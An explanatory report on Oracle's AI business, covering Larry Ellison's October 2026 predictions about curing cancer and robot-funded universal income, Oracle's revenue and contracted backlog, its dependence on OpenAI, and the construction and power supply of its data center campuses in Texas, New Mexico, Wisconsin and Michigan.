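# Oracle's AI infrastructure business and Larry Ellison's October 2026 predictions of abundance

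## What Ellison predicted, and what kind of company Oracle is

On 27 October 2026 Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, told the company's annual conference in Las Vegas that artificial intelligence (AI) would make everyone richer and healthier. He predicted that most cancers would disappear within five years, and certainly within ten. He also said that robots would do a growing share of human work, and that governments would tax what the robots produced and use the proceeds to pay everybody a high income. Ellison, who is 82, is Oracle's chairman, chief technology officer and largest shareholder. The company became known for its databases and business software, and by the time of the speech it was spending heavily to build data centers and rent out the AI chips inside them.

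The speech was a conversation with Seema Verma, who runs Oracle's health and life sciences business. Verma used to head the US agency that administers Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs for older and poorer Americans. *Oracle's Vision* (Ayala Or-El, 2026), a report for the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, gives the most detailed account, with Ellison's words in Hebrew. When Verma asked why medicine mattered so much to him, Ellison said that his mother had died of cancer during his first year at the University of Illinois. His family had decided he would become a doctor. He knew she was in the hospital, but he was in denial about how ill she was, and her death was an enormous shock.

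Ellison regularly speaks at the conference, and his talks usually include large claims. In 2025 he called AI "bigger than the railroads, bigger than the Industrial Revolution" (The National, 2025). Constellation Research's *Oracle CTO Larry Ellison on AI use cases* describes that year's keynote as nearly two hours of big AI ideas, on subjects including healthcare, agriculture and climate change. The 2026 speech differed mainly in that more of its claims came with numbers and deadlines.

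### The claims, taken separately

**Cancer.** Ellison said that most types of cancer would disappear within five years (by October 2031) and certainly within ten (by October 2036). He called this the greatest gift AI would give the world and insisted that it would reach everyone, not only rich people in New York or California. *AI will bring in universal income and everyone will get wealthier* (Nagraj, 2026) links the forecast to clinical trials, the staged tests in patients that a new drug must pass before doctors can prescribe it widely. According to Or-El, Ellison complained that trials take place mostly at large research hospitals in major cities and so recruit too narrow a range of people. Oracle's health software would connect to hospitals everywhere, including those that run a competitor's system, so patients could join a trial from anywhere. Ellison also described a trial network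 in Africa in which Oracle takes part.

In an earlier article, *Most Cancers Will Disappear Within 10 Years*, Or-El (2026) adds drug discovery and diagnosis to the areas where Ellison expects AI to help. Or-El also cautions that the forecast is Ellison's own and not a medical consensus.

The standard for success is unclear, because "disappear" could mean that doctors cure the disease, that they catch it early enough to prevent death, or that people no longer get it. The sources also differ. Or-El's Hebrew refers to most *types* of cancer, while Nagraj's English summary refers to most *cancers*. Fewer than ten common types cause the majority of cancer deaths worldwide, so most types could disappear while most of the deaths remained.

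**Surgery.** A surgeon who removes a tumor usually takes a margin of healthy tissue with it, because the eye cannot find the tumor's exact edge. Ellison said that robots would be able to see individual cells and might cut out only the cancerous ones, with very little harm to the surrounding tissue. He said they would improve from doing the job well to doing it almost perfectly, and at a lower cost. He had already said in 2025 that robots would be much better surgeons than people. Or-El records no date for the surgery prediction, so it is harder to hold Ellison to than the one about cancer.

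Ellison also predicted that robots would take on more and more of the jobs people would rather not do. Or-El reports that Ellison expects this world to arrive within the lifetimes of people now alive. He gave the example of a house. If labor is 80% of the cost and robots do all the building, the cost can fall by 80%. The seller would still make a profit, he said, but the price would no longer be several times the cost of the materials.

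Ellison put the 80% labor share forward as an "if", not as a figure about real houses, and the full 80% would be saved only if the robots cost nothing. If buying, powering and repairing them costs a quarter as much as human builders, the saving is 60%. If labor is also only half the original cost, the saving drops to under 40%. The example leaves out the price of land. The same limit applies to medicine. In a podcast for Cloud Wars, a site that covers the cloud industry, Verma said that 50 or 60% of costs are "labor-oriented" and mentioned high drug prices as a separate problem.

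**Taxes and income.** Governments now raise much of their money by taxing human work. Ellison proposed that they instead tax the economic value that robots produce, and use the money to guarantee everyone what he called a "universal high income". Elon Musk had already used the phrase and predicted that work will become optional in 10 to 20 years, according to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026). Knight's survey also shows that AI executives disagree about how to provide income support. Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic wrote that long-term support would probably be necessary if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, and suggested taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, no longer thinks that fixed cash payments alone are enough and would rather give citizens an ownership stake.

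Ellison attached one explicit condition to all this, that governments will need to change, which Hale (2026) puts in the headline of *Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison thinks AI could make us all rich*. Nothing Oracle builds can bring that about. The income also depends on his other claims, since a tax on robots raises money only if robots do a great deal of work cheaply enough to leave a surplus. Ellison attached no condition to the cancer deadline, according to Or-El's report. When he summed up, he said without qualification that AI would make everyone richer and healthier, but said only that he hoped it would make them smarter.

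Much of the conversation was also a sales pitch. *Larry Ellison's AI pitch to Epic hospitals* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Ellison used the keynote to offer Oracle's AI modules to hospitals that already run rival supplier Epic's electronic health record, the software in which a hospital keeps patient records and orders care. *Larry Ellison Says Oracle Health Modules Plug Into Epic* (Smith, 2026) quotes his modest comparison of Oracle's cancer module with Epic's: "Maybe ours is better. Maybe ours isn't. That's for you to decide."

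### Altman's warning

Altman, a guest at the same conference, warned that the road to Ellison's future is full of dangers, according to Or-El. *Oracle AI World 2026, Day 2* (2026), from the Japanese trade publication Cloud Watch, adds that he commented on recent security problems.

Altman had been more specific two months earlier, in a long interview with the podcaster David Senra. Huxiu's *Sam Altman's Latest Interview* (2026) reports that he worried most that AI would become so capable that people lose control of it, and that societies trying to prevent this would let power gather in the hands of a few companies, models or individuals. He also admitted that after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in 2023, he had wrongly expected AI to reshuffle the software industry quickly. Three years later he thought he had underestimated the inertia of companies' purchasing rules, internal procedures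 and people's habits, including his own habit of copying and pasting from his email by hand.

That admission probably matters more for Ellison's dates than the warning does. His predictions depend on hospitals, drug regulators and tax authorities, and there is little reason to expect these to change faster than the buyers of office software. Altman is not a neutral critic of Oracle, though, because OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy $300 billion of computing power from it over about five years, as Fortune (2025) reported.

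### What Oracle sells

Ellison co-founded Oracle in 1977, and the company is now based in Texas. Its original product is the database, which is software that stores an organization's records, such as every account and transaction at a bank, and finds them quickly and reliably. Customers rarely replace a database once their other systems depend on it, so Oracle has earned a steady income from licenses and support fees for decades.

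On top of the database, Oracle sells business applications, which companies use to run their accounts, payroll and purchasing. Large organizations use a family called Fusion and smaller ones use NetSuite. Customers increasingly rent these over the internet, which is known as software as a service. Oracle is now adding AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. One new product, Fusion Claw, limits an agent to the permissions of the employee it acts for. If that employee may approve payments of up to $100,000, the agent has to ask a human before approving a larger one. Cormac Watters, who is responsible for applications in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told Or-El that the share of Fusion customers using AI tools had gone from about 25% to about 80% in roughly a year. That is a fast increase, though it may include customers who use the tools only a little.

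Some people in the industry expect AI to destroy this business, because customers will have AI write their software instead of renting it. Ellison rejected that idea on stage. According to Smith, he argued that no supplier has ever finished an application for any industry, so hospitals, banks and hotels buy a package and then build their own additions. He said AI would let suppliers finish these applications, starting with healthcare because it is the hardest, followed by banking, retail, hospitality and government.

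The fastest-growing part of Oracle is cloud infrastructure, which rents out computing in data centers that Oracle runs, while customers bring their own software. AI developers want enormous amounts of computing, mostly on GPUs, the chips used to train and run most AI models. At the 2026 conference, Oracle also announced that it would offer TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and Oracle AI Workspace, a product it developed with OpenAI. Kang (2026), in *Oracle Expands Cooperation with OpenAI*, reports that Oracle plans to combine OpenAI's models and developer tools with its own applications and its customers' data, and to use more chip suppliers as demand for computing grows. OpenAI is therefore both a customer of Oracle's infrastructure business and a supplier to its applications business.

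Ellison is Oracle's chairman but does not run the company day to day. Clay Magouyrk and Mike Sicilia have been co-chief executives since September 2025, when Safra Catz became vice chair. Magouyrk rose through cloud infrastructure and Sicilia through software for particular industries. Their public promises are more modest than Ellison's vision of a world where robots do the work. *Oracle CEO* (Holland, 2026) quotes Sicilia promising to give people "more time to be human" by freeing them from the burdens of their computer systems.

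### Revenue, backlog and cash

Oracle's financial year starts in June, so the quarter to 31 August 2026 was the first of its fiscal 2027. Revenue divided as follows:

| Line of business | Revenue | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud infrastructure | $7.4 billion | 38% |
| Cloud applications | about $4.2 billion | 22% |
| Everything else (mainly software licenses and support, hardware, services) | about $7.7 billion | 40% |
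| Total | $19.3 billion | 100% |

Cloud infrastructure revenue rose 121% from a year earlier, when it must have been about $3.3 billion. If it keeps growing at that rate, it will soon exceed the revenue from all the older business in the bottom row. Oracle (2026) also reported earnings per share of $1.56, up 55%.

Oracle's contracted backlog drew more attention than any other figure. This is revenue that customers have signed for but Oracle has not yet earned, listed in its accounts as "remaining performance obligations". Cloud Wars puts it at $664 billion, up 46% in a year. That is more than eight and a half years of revenue at the August quarter's pace.

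A company can run short of cash even as its backlog and earnings rise if it spends heavily on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips. This spending is called capital expenditure. Free cash flow is the cash that a company's operations bring in, minus capital expenditure. When free cash flow is negative, the company has to cover the gap by drawing on its reserves, borrowing or selling new shares.

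Take an invented company that signs one customer for five years at $100 million a year. It spends $240 million on a data center, which opens halfway through the first year. Power and staff use up 40% of the revenue. In millions of dollars:

| Year | Revenue | Backlog at year's end | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
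| 1 | 50 | 450 | 30 | 240 | −210 | −210 |
| 2 | 100 | 350 | 60 | 0 | 60 | −150 |
| 3 | 100 | 250 | 60 | 0 | 60 | −90 |
| 4 | 100 | 150 | 60 | 0 | 60 | −30 |
| 5 | 100 | 50 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 6 | 50 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 |

In its first year this company is $210 million short of cash, yet it reports a profit, because accounting rules spread the cost of the data center over its useful life. If that is six years, the company records only $20 million of depreciation in the first half-year. After subtracting that and $20 million of running costs from $50 million of revenue, it reports a profit of $10 million before interest and tax. This is also how Oracle can have both higher earnings per share and negative free cash flow.

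The company gets its money back only in the fifth year. If it borrowed the $210 million at 6%, interest would use up more than half of the final $60 million gain. The backlog also depends on the customer continuing to pay. If the customer stopped paying at the end of the third year, the accounts would show $250 million of signed revenue still to come, but the company would be $90 million out of pocket and own a building full of three-year-old chips.

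## How Oracle's AI compute contracts work

In a compute contract, a customer commits to pay Oracle over several years to use AI chips that Oracle runs. Oracle often signs these contracts long before the chips are in place. It has not published its agreements with its largest customers, but its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, explains when a contract counts as backlog, when it counts as revenue, and what could go wrong in between.

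### From signature to revenue

When a customer signs a five-year contract, Oracle adds the fixed price of all five years to its backlog before sending a bill. The backlog consists of payments for services Oracle still owes, unpaid bills, and amounts Oracle will bill later, which are by far the largest part. At the end of May 2026 the backlog was $638 billion, and customers had paid in advance for only $15.4 billion of it, about 2.4%. The backlog excludes some charges that depend on future use, so a customer that uses more than it committed to may bring in extra revenue.

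Oracle then has to lease data center space, order chips and arrange a power supply to provide the capacity. These commitments can outlast the customer's contract. Oracle's operating leases, mostly for data centers and offices, had an average of 12 years left in May 2026. If the customer's price is fixed and electricity becomes more expensive, Oracle pays the difference.

Oracle starts recording revenue on the day the service becomes available to the customer, who first has to accept the equipment. Acceptance now takes only 24 hours at Abilene, the Texas campus where OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese transcript of Oracle's September 2026 earnings call. Oracle records the revenue evenly over the contract term, or according to use if the customer pays by consumption. It bills cloud customers monthly, quarterly or annually, and normally expects payment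 within 30 days.

If Oracle delivers capacity late, the revenue from it is delayed too. The backlog does not shrink, but Oracle may already be paying for a building that earns nothing. Oracle also warns in its annual report that late components could expose it to penalties or other remedies under its contracts. Its ordinary service guarantees have cost it very little in the past, but that is a poor guide to what a customer waiting for a gigawatt of capacity could claim. Oracle has not disclosed the size of the penalties in its biggest contracts, or whether a long enough delay would let the customer end the contract.

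It would be much worse for Oracle if a large customer could not pay. Oracle generally takes no collateral for what customers owe it. It relies on credit checks and, in some contracts, prepayment, which it says cannot remove the risk. Oracle says that if a key customer failed, it could be "locked into multi-year commitments for excess data center space" and would still owe the money it had borrowed to equip that space. It might also have to write down the equipment. Oracle adds that some of its customers may be heavily in debt, and that parts of its infrastructure business depend on a few large customers.

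The backlog still overstates what Oracle would lose. At any moment, its exposure is what it has spent or promised to landlords and suppliers, minus what the customer has already paid. If a customer got into trouble when half its capacity was ready, Oracle would lose the revenue from the other half, but it could also delay or cancel some of the spending. It could easily do without chips it had not yet ordered, though it would find it much harder to get out of a long lease.

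### Prepayment and customer-supplied hardware

In its results for the quarter to May 2026, Oracle described two newer forms of contract in which the customer pays at the start for the GPUs, the most expensive part. The customer either pays Oracle in advance to buy the GPUs, or buys them itself and has Oracle house and operate them. Most of the growth in the backlog between December 2025 and May 2026 came from such contracts. Verdict reported in June that customers had prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of hardware under them, which Oracle said reduced the amount of capital it had to raise.

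The invented company from the previous section shows the difference. Suppose that $160 million of the $240 million it spent on its data center went on chips. In the two newer forms the customer covers that $160 million and pays correspondingly less each year. In millions of dollars:

| | Standard contract | Prepaid chips | Customer-supplied chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backlog at signing | 500 | 500 | 340 |
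| Company's own money needed before opening | 240 | 80 | 80 |
| Gain if the customer pays to the end | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Position if the customer stops paying after year 3 | −90 | −10 | −10 |
| Owner of the chips | Company | Company | Customer |

For simplicity, the example gives Oracle the same profit before interest in all three cases, but the company has far less to lose in the newer two. A real customer that put up two thirds of the money would probably ask for a better price, so Oracle may be giving up some profit in exchange for the lower risk. The table also shows why backlog figures are hard to compare over time. If Oracle leaves customer-supplied chips out of its revenue, as the example assumes, a data center of the same size adds less to the backlog than under a standard contract.

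When a customer pays more than a year ahead, the payment can count partly as a loan to Oracle under accounting rules, which raises both Oracle's interest expense and its revenue. Suppose the customer pays $100 million two years early and the interest rate is 6%. Oracle would record about $12 million of interest expense over the two years and then about $112 million of revenue on delivery, although it received only $100 million. Oracle describes the interest in fiscal 2026 as immaterial, but it will grow if more customers pay this way.

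They seem to be doing so. Oracle received $4.6 billion of these long-dated prepayments in fiscal 2026 and none in the two years before. In the quarter to August 2026, it reported capital expenditure of $28 billion, or $18 billion after deducting prepayments, so customers must have prepaid about $10 billion. Oracle signed more than $30 billion of AI contracts in that quarter, and AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*, a summary of the September call, puts the "vast majority" of new contracts in one of the two newer forms. Hilary Maxson, Oracle's chief financial officer, said on the call that the additions to the backlog would not affect revenue or capital expenditure until fiscal 2028 or later.

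These contracts make the newest part of Oracle's backlog safer, but they reduce the risk of the whole backlog much less. The $75 billion of hardware equaled about 12% of the backlog in May 2026, and Oracle had signed most of the rest before it began to report these types of contract as the main source of growth.

### How quickly the backlog becomes revenue

Oracle's backlog was $138 billion in May 2025. It then more than tripled in a single quarter and has since grown by another $209 billion.

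| End of quarter | Backlog | Change as reported | Main source of the increase, according to Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | $455 billion | +$317 billion | Four multi-billion-dollar contracts with three customers |
| November 2025 | $523 billion | +$68 billion | Meta, NVIDIA and others |
| February 2026 | $553 billion | +$29 billion | AI contracts needing no extra fundraising |
| May 2026 | $638 billion | +$85 billion | Prepaid or customer-supplied GPUs |
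| August 2026 | $664 billion | +$26 billion | More than $30 billion of new AI contracts |

(The first change is the difference between two published totals. The others do not add up exactly because of rounding.) In the last row, the backlog grew by less than the value of the new AI contracts because revenue leaves the backlog as Oracle earns it. Oracle's revenue was $19.3 billion in the quarter, so for the backlog to grow by $26 billion, Oracle must have signed as much as about $45 billion of new business and renewals.

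The annual report also contains a timetable for the $638 billion. Oracle's financial year ends in May, so the periods match its fiscal years:

| Period | Share of backlog | Amount | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fiscal 2027 | 12% | $77 billion | $77 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 and 2029 | 34% | $217 billion | $108 billion |
| Fiscal 2030 and 2031 | 34% | $217 billion | $108 billion |
| Later | 20% | $128 billion | |

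Oracle expects total revenue of at least $90 billion in fiscal 2027. Customers had already signed contracts for about 85% of that when the year began, and the rest has to come from renewals and new sales. The forecast is therefore fairly solid, as long as the capacity opens on time.

Revenue has to jump more in the following years. In September, Maxson said that Oracle expected about half of the $664 billion backlog, or $332 billion, to become revenue within 36 months, compared with 46% in the May timetable. *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business* (Mark, 2026), a post on an investment blog, puts the share due within 12 months at 13%, close to the 12% in the annual report. That would be about $86 billion in the first year, leaving about $246 billion for the next two, or $123 billion a year.

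Oracle's total revenue in those years would be higher than this if customers for its older software keep renewing their support contracts. Most renew annually, so the backlog contains at most about a year of that income. Oracle's timetable therefore implies perhaps twice the $67 billion of revenue it had in fiscal 2026. "About half" is imprecise, however. If the share is 47%, the three-year average falls from $111 billion to $104 billion, which would still be a very large increase.

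### The OpenAI agreement

OpenAI and Oracle announced in July 2025 that they would develop 4.5 gigawatts of data center capacity in the United States. The $300 billion agreement became public later that year. In November 2026, *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026) still described it as a five-year contract of that size. If the money buys exactly those 4.5 gigawatts, OpenAI will pay about $13 billion a year per gigawatt.

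The $300 billion over five years averages $60 billion a year. It is also 45% of the August 2026 backlog, assuming Oracle has yet to earn almost all of the $300 billion. Oracle's filings don't show whether that share is right. The annual report attributes the $500 billion rise in the backlog during fiscal 2026 to "certain significant cloud contracts". Accounting rules let a company group its customers this way, as capefearadvisors points out in the financial newsletter *Oracle, Adding It Up*.

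Oracle's backlog rose by $317 billion in the quarter to August 2025, when the company signed those four contracts with three customers. A $300 billion agreement would account for nearly all of that increase, which is hard to explain otherwise. capefearadvisors also points to a filing of 30 June 2025, in which Oracle disclosed a contract that it expected to bring in more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028, but did not name the customer. If the customer was OpenAI, the payments may start at about half the five-year average and rise later, or the $300 billion may combine more than one contract.

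Oracle has little experience depending so heavily on one customer. No customer provided 10% or more of its revenue in fiscal 2026, so OpenAI must have accounted for less than $6.7 billion. OpenAI's spending with Oracle would have to rise at least about ninefold to reach $60 billion a year. If the $300 billion were spread evenly over five years from June 2027, OpenAI would provide $120 billion, or 55%, of the $217 billion that Oracle had already signed for fiscal 2028 and 2029.

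OpenAI does not yet earn enough to pay such a bill. Mark puts its annualized revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at roughly $50 billion, and attributes the $70 billion figure circulating among investors to a difference in accounting. An investment blog is a weak source for such an important number, but even the higher figure would leave OpenAI only $10 billion a year after paying Oracle $60 billion, and that would have to cover all its other costs, including staff and other computing suppliers.

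The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because it sets today's revenue against bills that mostly fall due later. If OpenAI could afford to spend half its revenue on Oracle, which is probably generous, it would need revenue of $120 billion a year, 2.4 times its current level. Getting there would take growth of about 55% a year over two years, or about 34% a year over three. Those rates are high for a company of that size but not absurd in this market. Oracle's own cloud infrastructure revenue, now about $30 billion a year, has more than doubled in the past year.

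Until its revenue catches up, OpenAI would have to pay part of the bill with money from investors or lenders, and that money could become scarce just when its growth disappoints. Oracle said in November 2026 that the OpenAI contract was fully funded (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). The statement followed Oracle's own fundraising, so it seems to concern the cost of building the capacity, and it does not cover how OpenAI will pay to use that capacity for five years.

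The product partnership announced at the October conference, which includes Oracle AI Workspace, gives OpenAI another way to reach Oracle's business customers. If those customers buy a lot, some of the money will help OpenAI pay its computing bill. But that bill, at $60 billion a year, is about two thirds of the revenue Oracle expects from its entire business in fiscal 2027, so the partnership could cover only a small part of it. The partnership also makes the two companies more dependent on each other. Oracle would have more to lose from a dispute with OpenAI than with an ordinary tenant, and might be more willing to renegotiate if OpenAI fell behind.

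### Could Oracle find other customers?

Oracle has large buyers besides OpenAI. It named Facebook's owner Meta and the chip designer NVIDIA when it explained the $68 billion increase in the quarter to November 2025. Both are better placed to pay than OpenAI because they have large, profitable businesses. But NVIDIA's orders are less independent evidence of demand than Meta's, because NVIDIA makes GPUs that Oracle buys and so benefits when Oracle builds more data centers.

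The case for Oracle is that it could rent OpenAI's capacity to another customer if it had to. Figures that Magouyrk, the co-chief executive, gave on the September call support this. Oracle's GPUs were 97.9% utilized in the quarter to August. Oracle also re-rented every GPU whose contract ended that quarter, either to the same customer or to a new one, at a price 20% higher. Most of those GPUs were at least four years old.

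The renewal price is more informative than the utilization rate. Utilization near 100% shows that Oracle has little spare capacity, but it might include chips that customers have rented and left idle, depending on how Oracle defines the term. A renewal price shows what a customer will pay today, when it is free to leave. It also helps in assessing an old worry about AI data centers, that new chips will make existing ones worthless before they have earned back their cost. Oracle spreads the cost of its servers over six years, which looks reasonable, perhaps even cautious, if customers will pay more for a chip in its fifth year than they did in its first.

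Still, the evidence comes from a single quarter and probably covers few chips. Chips that were at least four years old in the summer of 2026 date from 2022 or earlier, before ChatGPT set off the building boom. By comparison, Oracle delivered more than 300,000 new GPUs in the quarter to August. It is much easier to find customers for a few old chips during a shortage than for several gigawatts of them at once. Oracle says demand is growing faster than supply, and prices for old equipment are likely to stay high only while that continues.

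If OpenAI ran out of money and stopped paying, the most plausible reason would be that customers or investors had lost some of their enthusiasm for AI. Other AI developers would then probably be cutting back too, and demand for the capacity OpenAI gave up would be weak.

Under the standard contract, the invented company was $90 million out of pocket when its customer stopped paying after the third year. How much of that it recovered would depend on the new rental price. If it could immediately rent out the chips for 20% more than the old price, it would earn $80 million a year after running costs and recover its money in about 14 months. At half the old price, it would earn only $10 million a year, or $35 million over the three and a half years left of the chips' six-year life.

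Prepayments are better evidence than the utilization rate that Oracle will get paid, because Oracle already has the money. A customer that pays for its chips in advance has also shown that it has the cash and has a strong reason to stay. Oracle received roughly $10 billion in prepayments in the August quarter, but it has not disclosed how much of that, if any, came from OpenAI.

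## How Oracle builds and powers its data centers

Most of the work on a compute contract happens before the customer accepts the chips. Another company usually builds the data center, and Oracle leases it, installs the chips and runs it.

The clearest example of divided ownership is in New Mexico. A subsidiary of the investment firm Blue Owl Capital is building a campus called Project Jupiter in Doña Ana County, near the Mexican border, and Oracle will be the main tenant, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*. *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's data center directory, lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. Oracle's *AI Data Centers*, a page of announcements aimed largely at people who live near the sites, lists the developer Vantage as its partner in Wisconsin,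 and Related Digital and the investment firm Blackstone as its partners in Michigan. Ownership is probably divided similarly at those sites.

### From land to a bill

The developer first needs a site with room for several very large buildings close together. GPUs that train a model together exchange data constantly, and longer cables slow them down. Oracle said in October 2025 that it keeps each of its biggest campuses within a two-kilometer radius for this reason, and that it was using the design at Abilene, Texas.

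The permits a campus needs depend partly on its power source. A campus that draws on the grid may need new transmission lines, which a state regulator has to approve. A campus that burns or converts gas on site needs an air permit and a pipeline. Builders can often put up the walls before the power supply is settled, so a campus can look nearly finished from the air months before it earns any revenue.

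Neighbors of data centers often worry about water use, because many older facilities cool their equipment by evaporating water. Oracle uses a closed loop that recirculates the same liquid. The company says this reduces water use at its largest AI data centers to about that of a typical office building.

The chips come late in the process and lose value while they wait for power. Oracle installs them in racks, connects and tests them, and hands them over for acceptance. It completes these final steps one building at a time on each campus, so it can bill for the first building while others are still under construction.

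### Abilene

Abilene is the only one of Oracle's five largest sites that was delivering capacity by September 2026. Oracle had delivered six of its eight buildings to the customer. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes Magouyrk as saying that they provide 618 megawatts, or 75% of the site's capacity. That works out at 103 megawatts per building and about 824 megawatts for the finished campus. Magouyrk called Shackelford, the next Texas site, Oracle's "next gigawatt-scale campus", which suggests that Abilene is also gigawatt-scale and that the 824 megawatts may leave out cooling and other overheads. Oracle's photographs of Abilene show a turbine plant on the site.

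Oracle delivered 131,000 GPUs there in the quarter to August 2026, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter. Over roughly the same period, the share of the campus that had been delivered rose from 42% to 75%, an increase of about 270 megawatts. Each GPU therefore accounts for roughly 2.1 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment in the hall, and each building holds around 50,000 GPUs.

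The 24-hour acceptance at Abilene lets Oracle start earning revenue sooner. If the campus earns $13 billion a year per gigawatt, as the OpenAI agreement seems to imply, one building brings in about $3.7 million a day, so cutting two weeks from acceptance would bring forward some $50 million per building. OpenAI's use of the site to train GPT-6 Astra is better evidence that the machines work than the speed of acceptance is, because training a large model puts thousands of GPUs under load together for a long time.

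Oracle nearly met its short-range forecast for Abilene. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Oracle expected to deliver another 35% of the campus within three months, bringing the total to 77%. The actual total was 75%. Oracle's company-wide forecast was less accurate. An Oracle blog post from the same month said that deliveries in the August quarter were "approaching 1GW", but Oracle delivered 850 megawatts.

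### The four campuses still under construction

The June post also gave contract and first delivery dates for each large site. The delivery dates below are apparently calendar half-years, since the post marks fiscal periods separately.

| Site | Contract | First delivery | Power | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shackelford County, Texas | August 2025 | First half of 2027 | 115 megawatts available by June 2026 | Data halls under construction |
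| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | September 2025 | First half of 2027 | Gas fuel cells on site | Under construction; air permit under review in October 2026 and gas pipeline late |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | September 2025 | Second half of 2027 | Grid | Under construction; application for grid connection revised |
| Saline Township, Michigan | October 2025 | Second half of 2027 | Grid | First data hall enclosed; transmission towers complete |

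The Shackelford and Michigan sites have had the fewest reported problems. Shackelford got its first 115 megawatts of power more than a month early. In Michigan, all 18 structures for the transmission line are up, and crews are installing and testing the main electrical systems. Oracle expected the core of the Michigan network to be ready by the end of 2026. The transmission line matters more than the enclosed data hall because Oracle can usually speed up construction by hiring more people but has much less control over a grid connection.

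Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion in Active Data Center* describes a new Texas moratorium on data center approvals but forecasts little effect on work already under way. The Abilene and Shackelford campuses should therefore be fairly safe, although further campuses in the state could be harder to start.

Oracle's campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin, which it calls Project Lighthouse, depends on a new grid connection. American Transmission Co., which would build the connection, needs a state certificate before it can start. Oracle said in September that it was working with the company on a revised application. Magouyrk told analysts that construction was going very well and that talks with the electricity regulator were continuing, according to Wallstreetcn. Even if construction goes well, the campus could open late if the grid connection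 is delayed.

The other issue in Wisconsin is who pays for the added demand, because large new users can raise everyone's electricity bills if the utility has to buy more power or build more lines. In October, Oracle offered to absorb $300 million of rising energy costs linked to Point Beach, a nuclear plant in the state. That is a lot for a local dispute, but a one-gigawatt campus would earn it in a little over a week at $13 billion a year, so Oracle can afford the offer if it gets a campus connected sooner.

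### New Mexico's gas supply

Project Jupiter is the largest of the five sites and has had the most trouble. It is designed for 2.45 gigawatts and has a stated value of up to $165 billion. In April 2026, Oracle switched its planned power source from conventional gas-fired generation to fuel cells from Bloom Energy. Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. This produces much less nitrogen oxide, a pollutant that harms the lungs, but still releases carbon dioxide. The cells would form a private power network on the site, so the campus would not need electricity from local utilities.

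The new plan needs an air permit from the New Mexico Environment Department. Oracle submitted an updated application, asked the department in July to approve it, and revised the design again in October after the department's review and public comments. Oracle says the latest revision lowers permitted emissions by 35% and cuts the greenhouse gas limit by more than 3 million tons a year. If the 35% applies to greenhouse gases, the earlier plan would have allowed nearly 9 million tons a year and the new one would still allow between 5 and 6 million. Actual emissions could be lower than these limits, especially in the first years.

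Oracle has also asked for bids to supply 2 gigawatts of renewable energy in New Mexico between 2027 and 2031. *Oracle Promised 2 GW of Renewable Energy for New Mexico* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, points out that the campus itself will stay on gas and mentions protests and court disputes over the project. Because the campus will have its own power network, the wind and solar plants would presumably supply other customers. They could offset the campus's emissions in Oracle's accounts and reduce emissions elsewhere in the state, but they would not improve the air near the fuel cells.

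Gas supply has become the more urgent problem. The campus needs a pipeline almost 18 miles long, and the state land commissioner twice blocked its route over strain on water supplies and increased emissions, according to an earlier Darth Sahara article. Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg reporting, says the completion date slipped from 15 August 2026 to 1 February 2027. Costs had already risen, which Hess (2026), in *Oracle's New Mexico data center reportedly hits cost overruns*, blamed on local concerns about the project's energy needs.

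In September Oracle sent the developer a notice of force majeure, a contract term that excuses a company from obligations it cannot meet because of events outside its control. Wheatley explains that Oracle wanted the right to delay its payments if the campus was not online by its target date in 2028, and was not trying to leave the project. Oracle said at the same time that the project "remains on our planned schedule", and Blue Owl said its financial commitments had not changed.

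These statements could all be true. A pipeline finished in February 2027 could still supply a first hall by June 2027, and the 2028 date seems to refer to the whole campus. But a company has little reason to send such a notice unless it thinks a delay is a real possibility, so the notice is probably better evidence of Oracle's expectations than the press statement.

As a fallback, Oracle can bring in gas by truck. Nexithon Technologies says this costs four times as much as pipeline gas and that Oracle has already done it for more than a year at a data center near Salt Lake City. Fuel is a small part of what an AI data center costs. If pipeline gas costs $3 per million British thermal units (BTU) and the fuel cells turn half its energy into electricity, running 100 megawatts for a year would take about $18 million of pipeline gas or $72 million of trucked gas. The same 100 megawatts would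 earn about $1.3 billion, so the extra $54 million is roughly 4% of revenue, far less than Oracle would lose by leaving the chips switched off.

Trucks would be a poor way to supply the whole campus, though. If each one carries 500 million BTU, 100 megawatts would take about 33 deliveries a day, and the full 2.45 gigawatts would take about 800. Oracle could probably open the first hall or two with trucked fuel, but the rest will have to wait for the pipeline, and none of it can run without the air permit.

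### Chips from AMD and Google

Most of Oracle's AI capacity runs on Nvidia GPUs. Oracle planned to deliver its first systems from Nvidia's new Vera Rubin generation in the quarter ending November 2026, and Magouyrk said in September that their manufacturing yield and performance were better than expected. A new generation can also cause delays, because its racks may need different power and cooling than the builders planned for.

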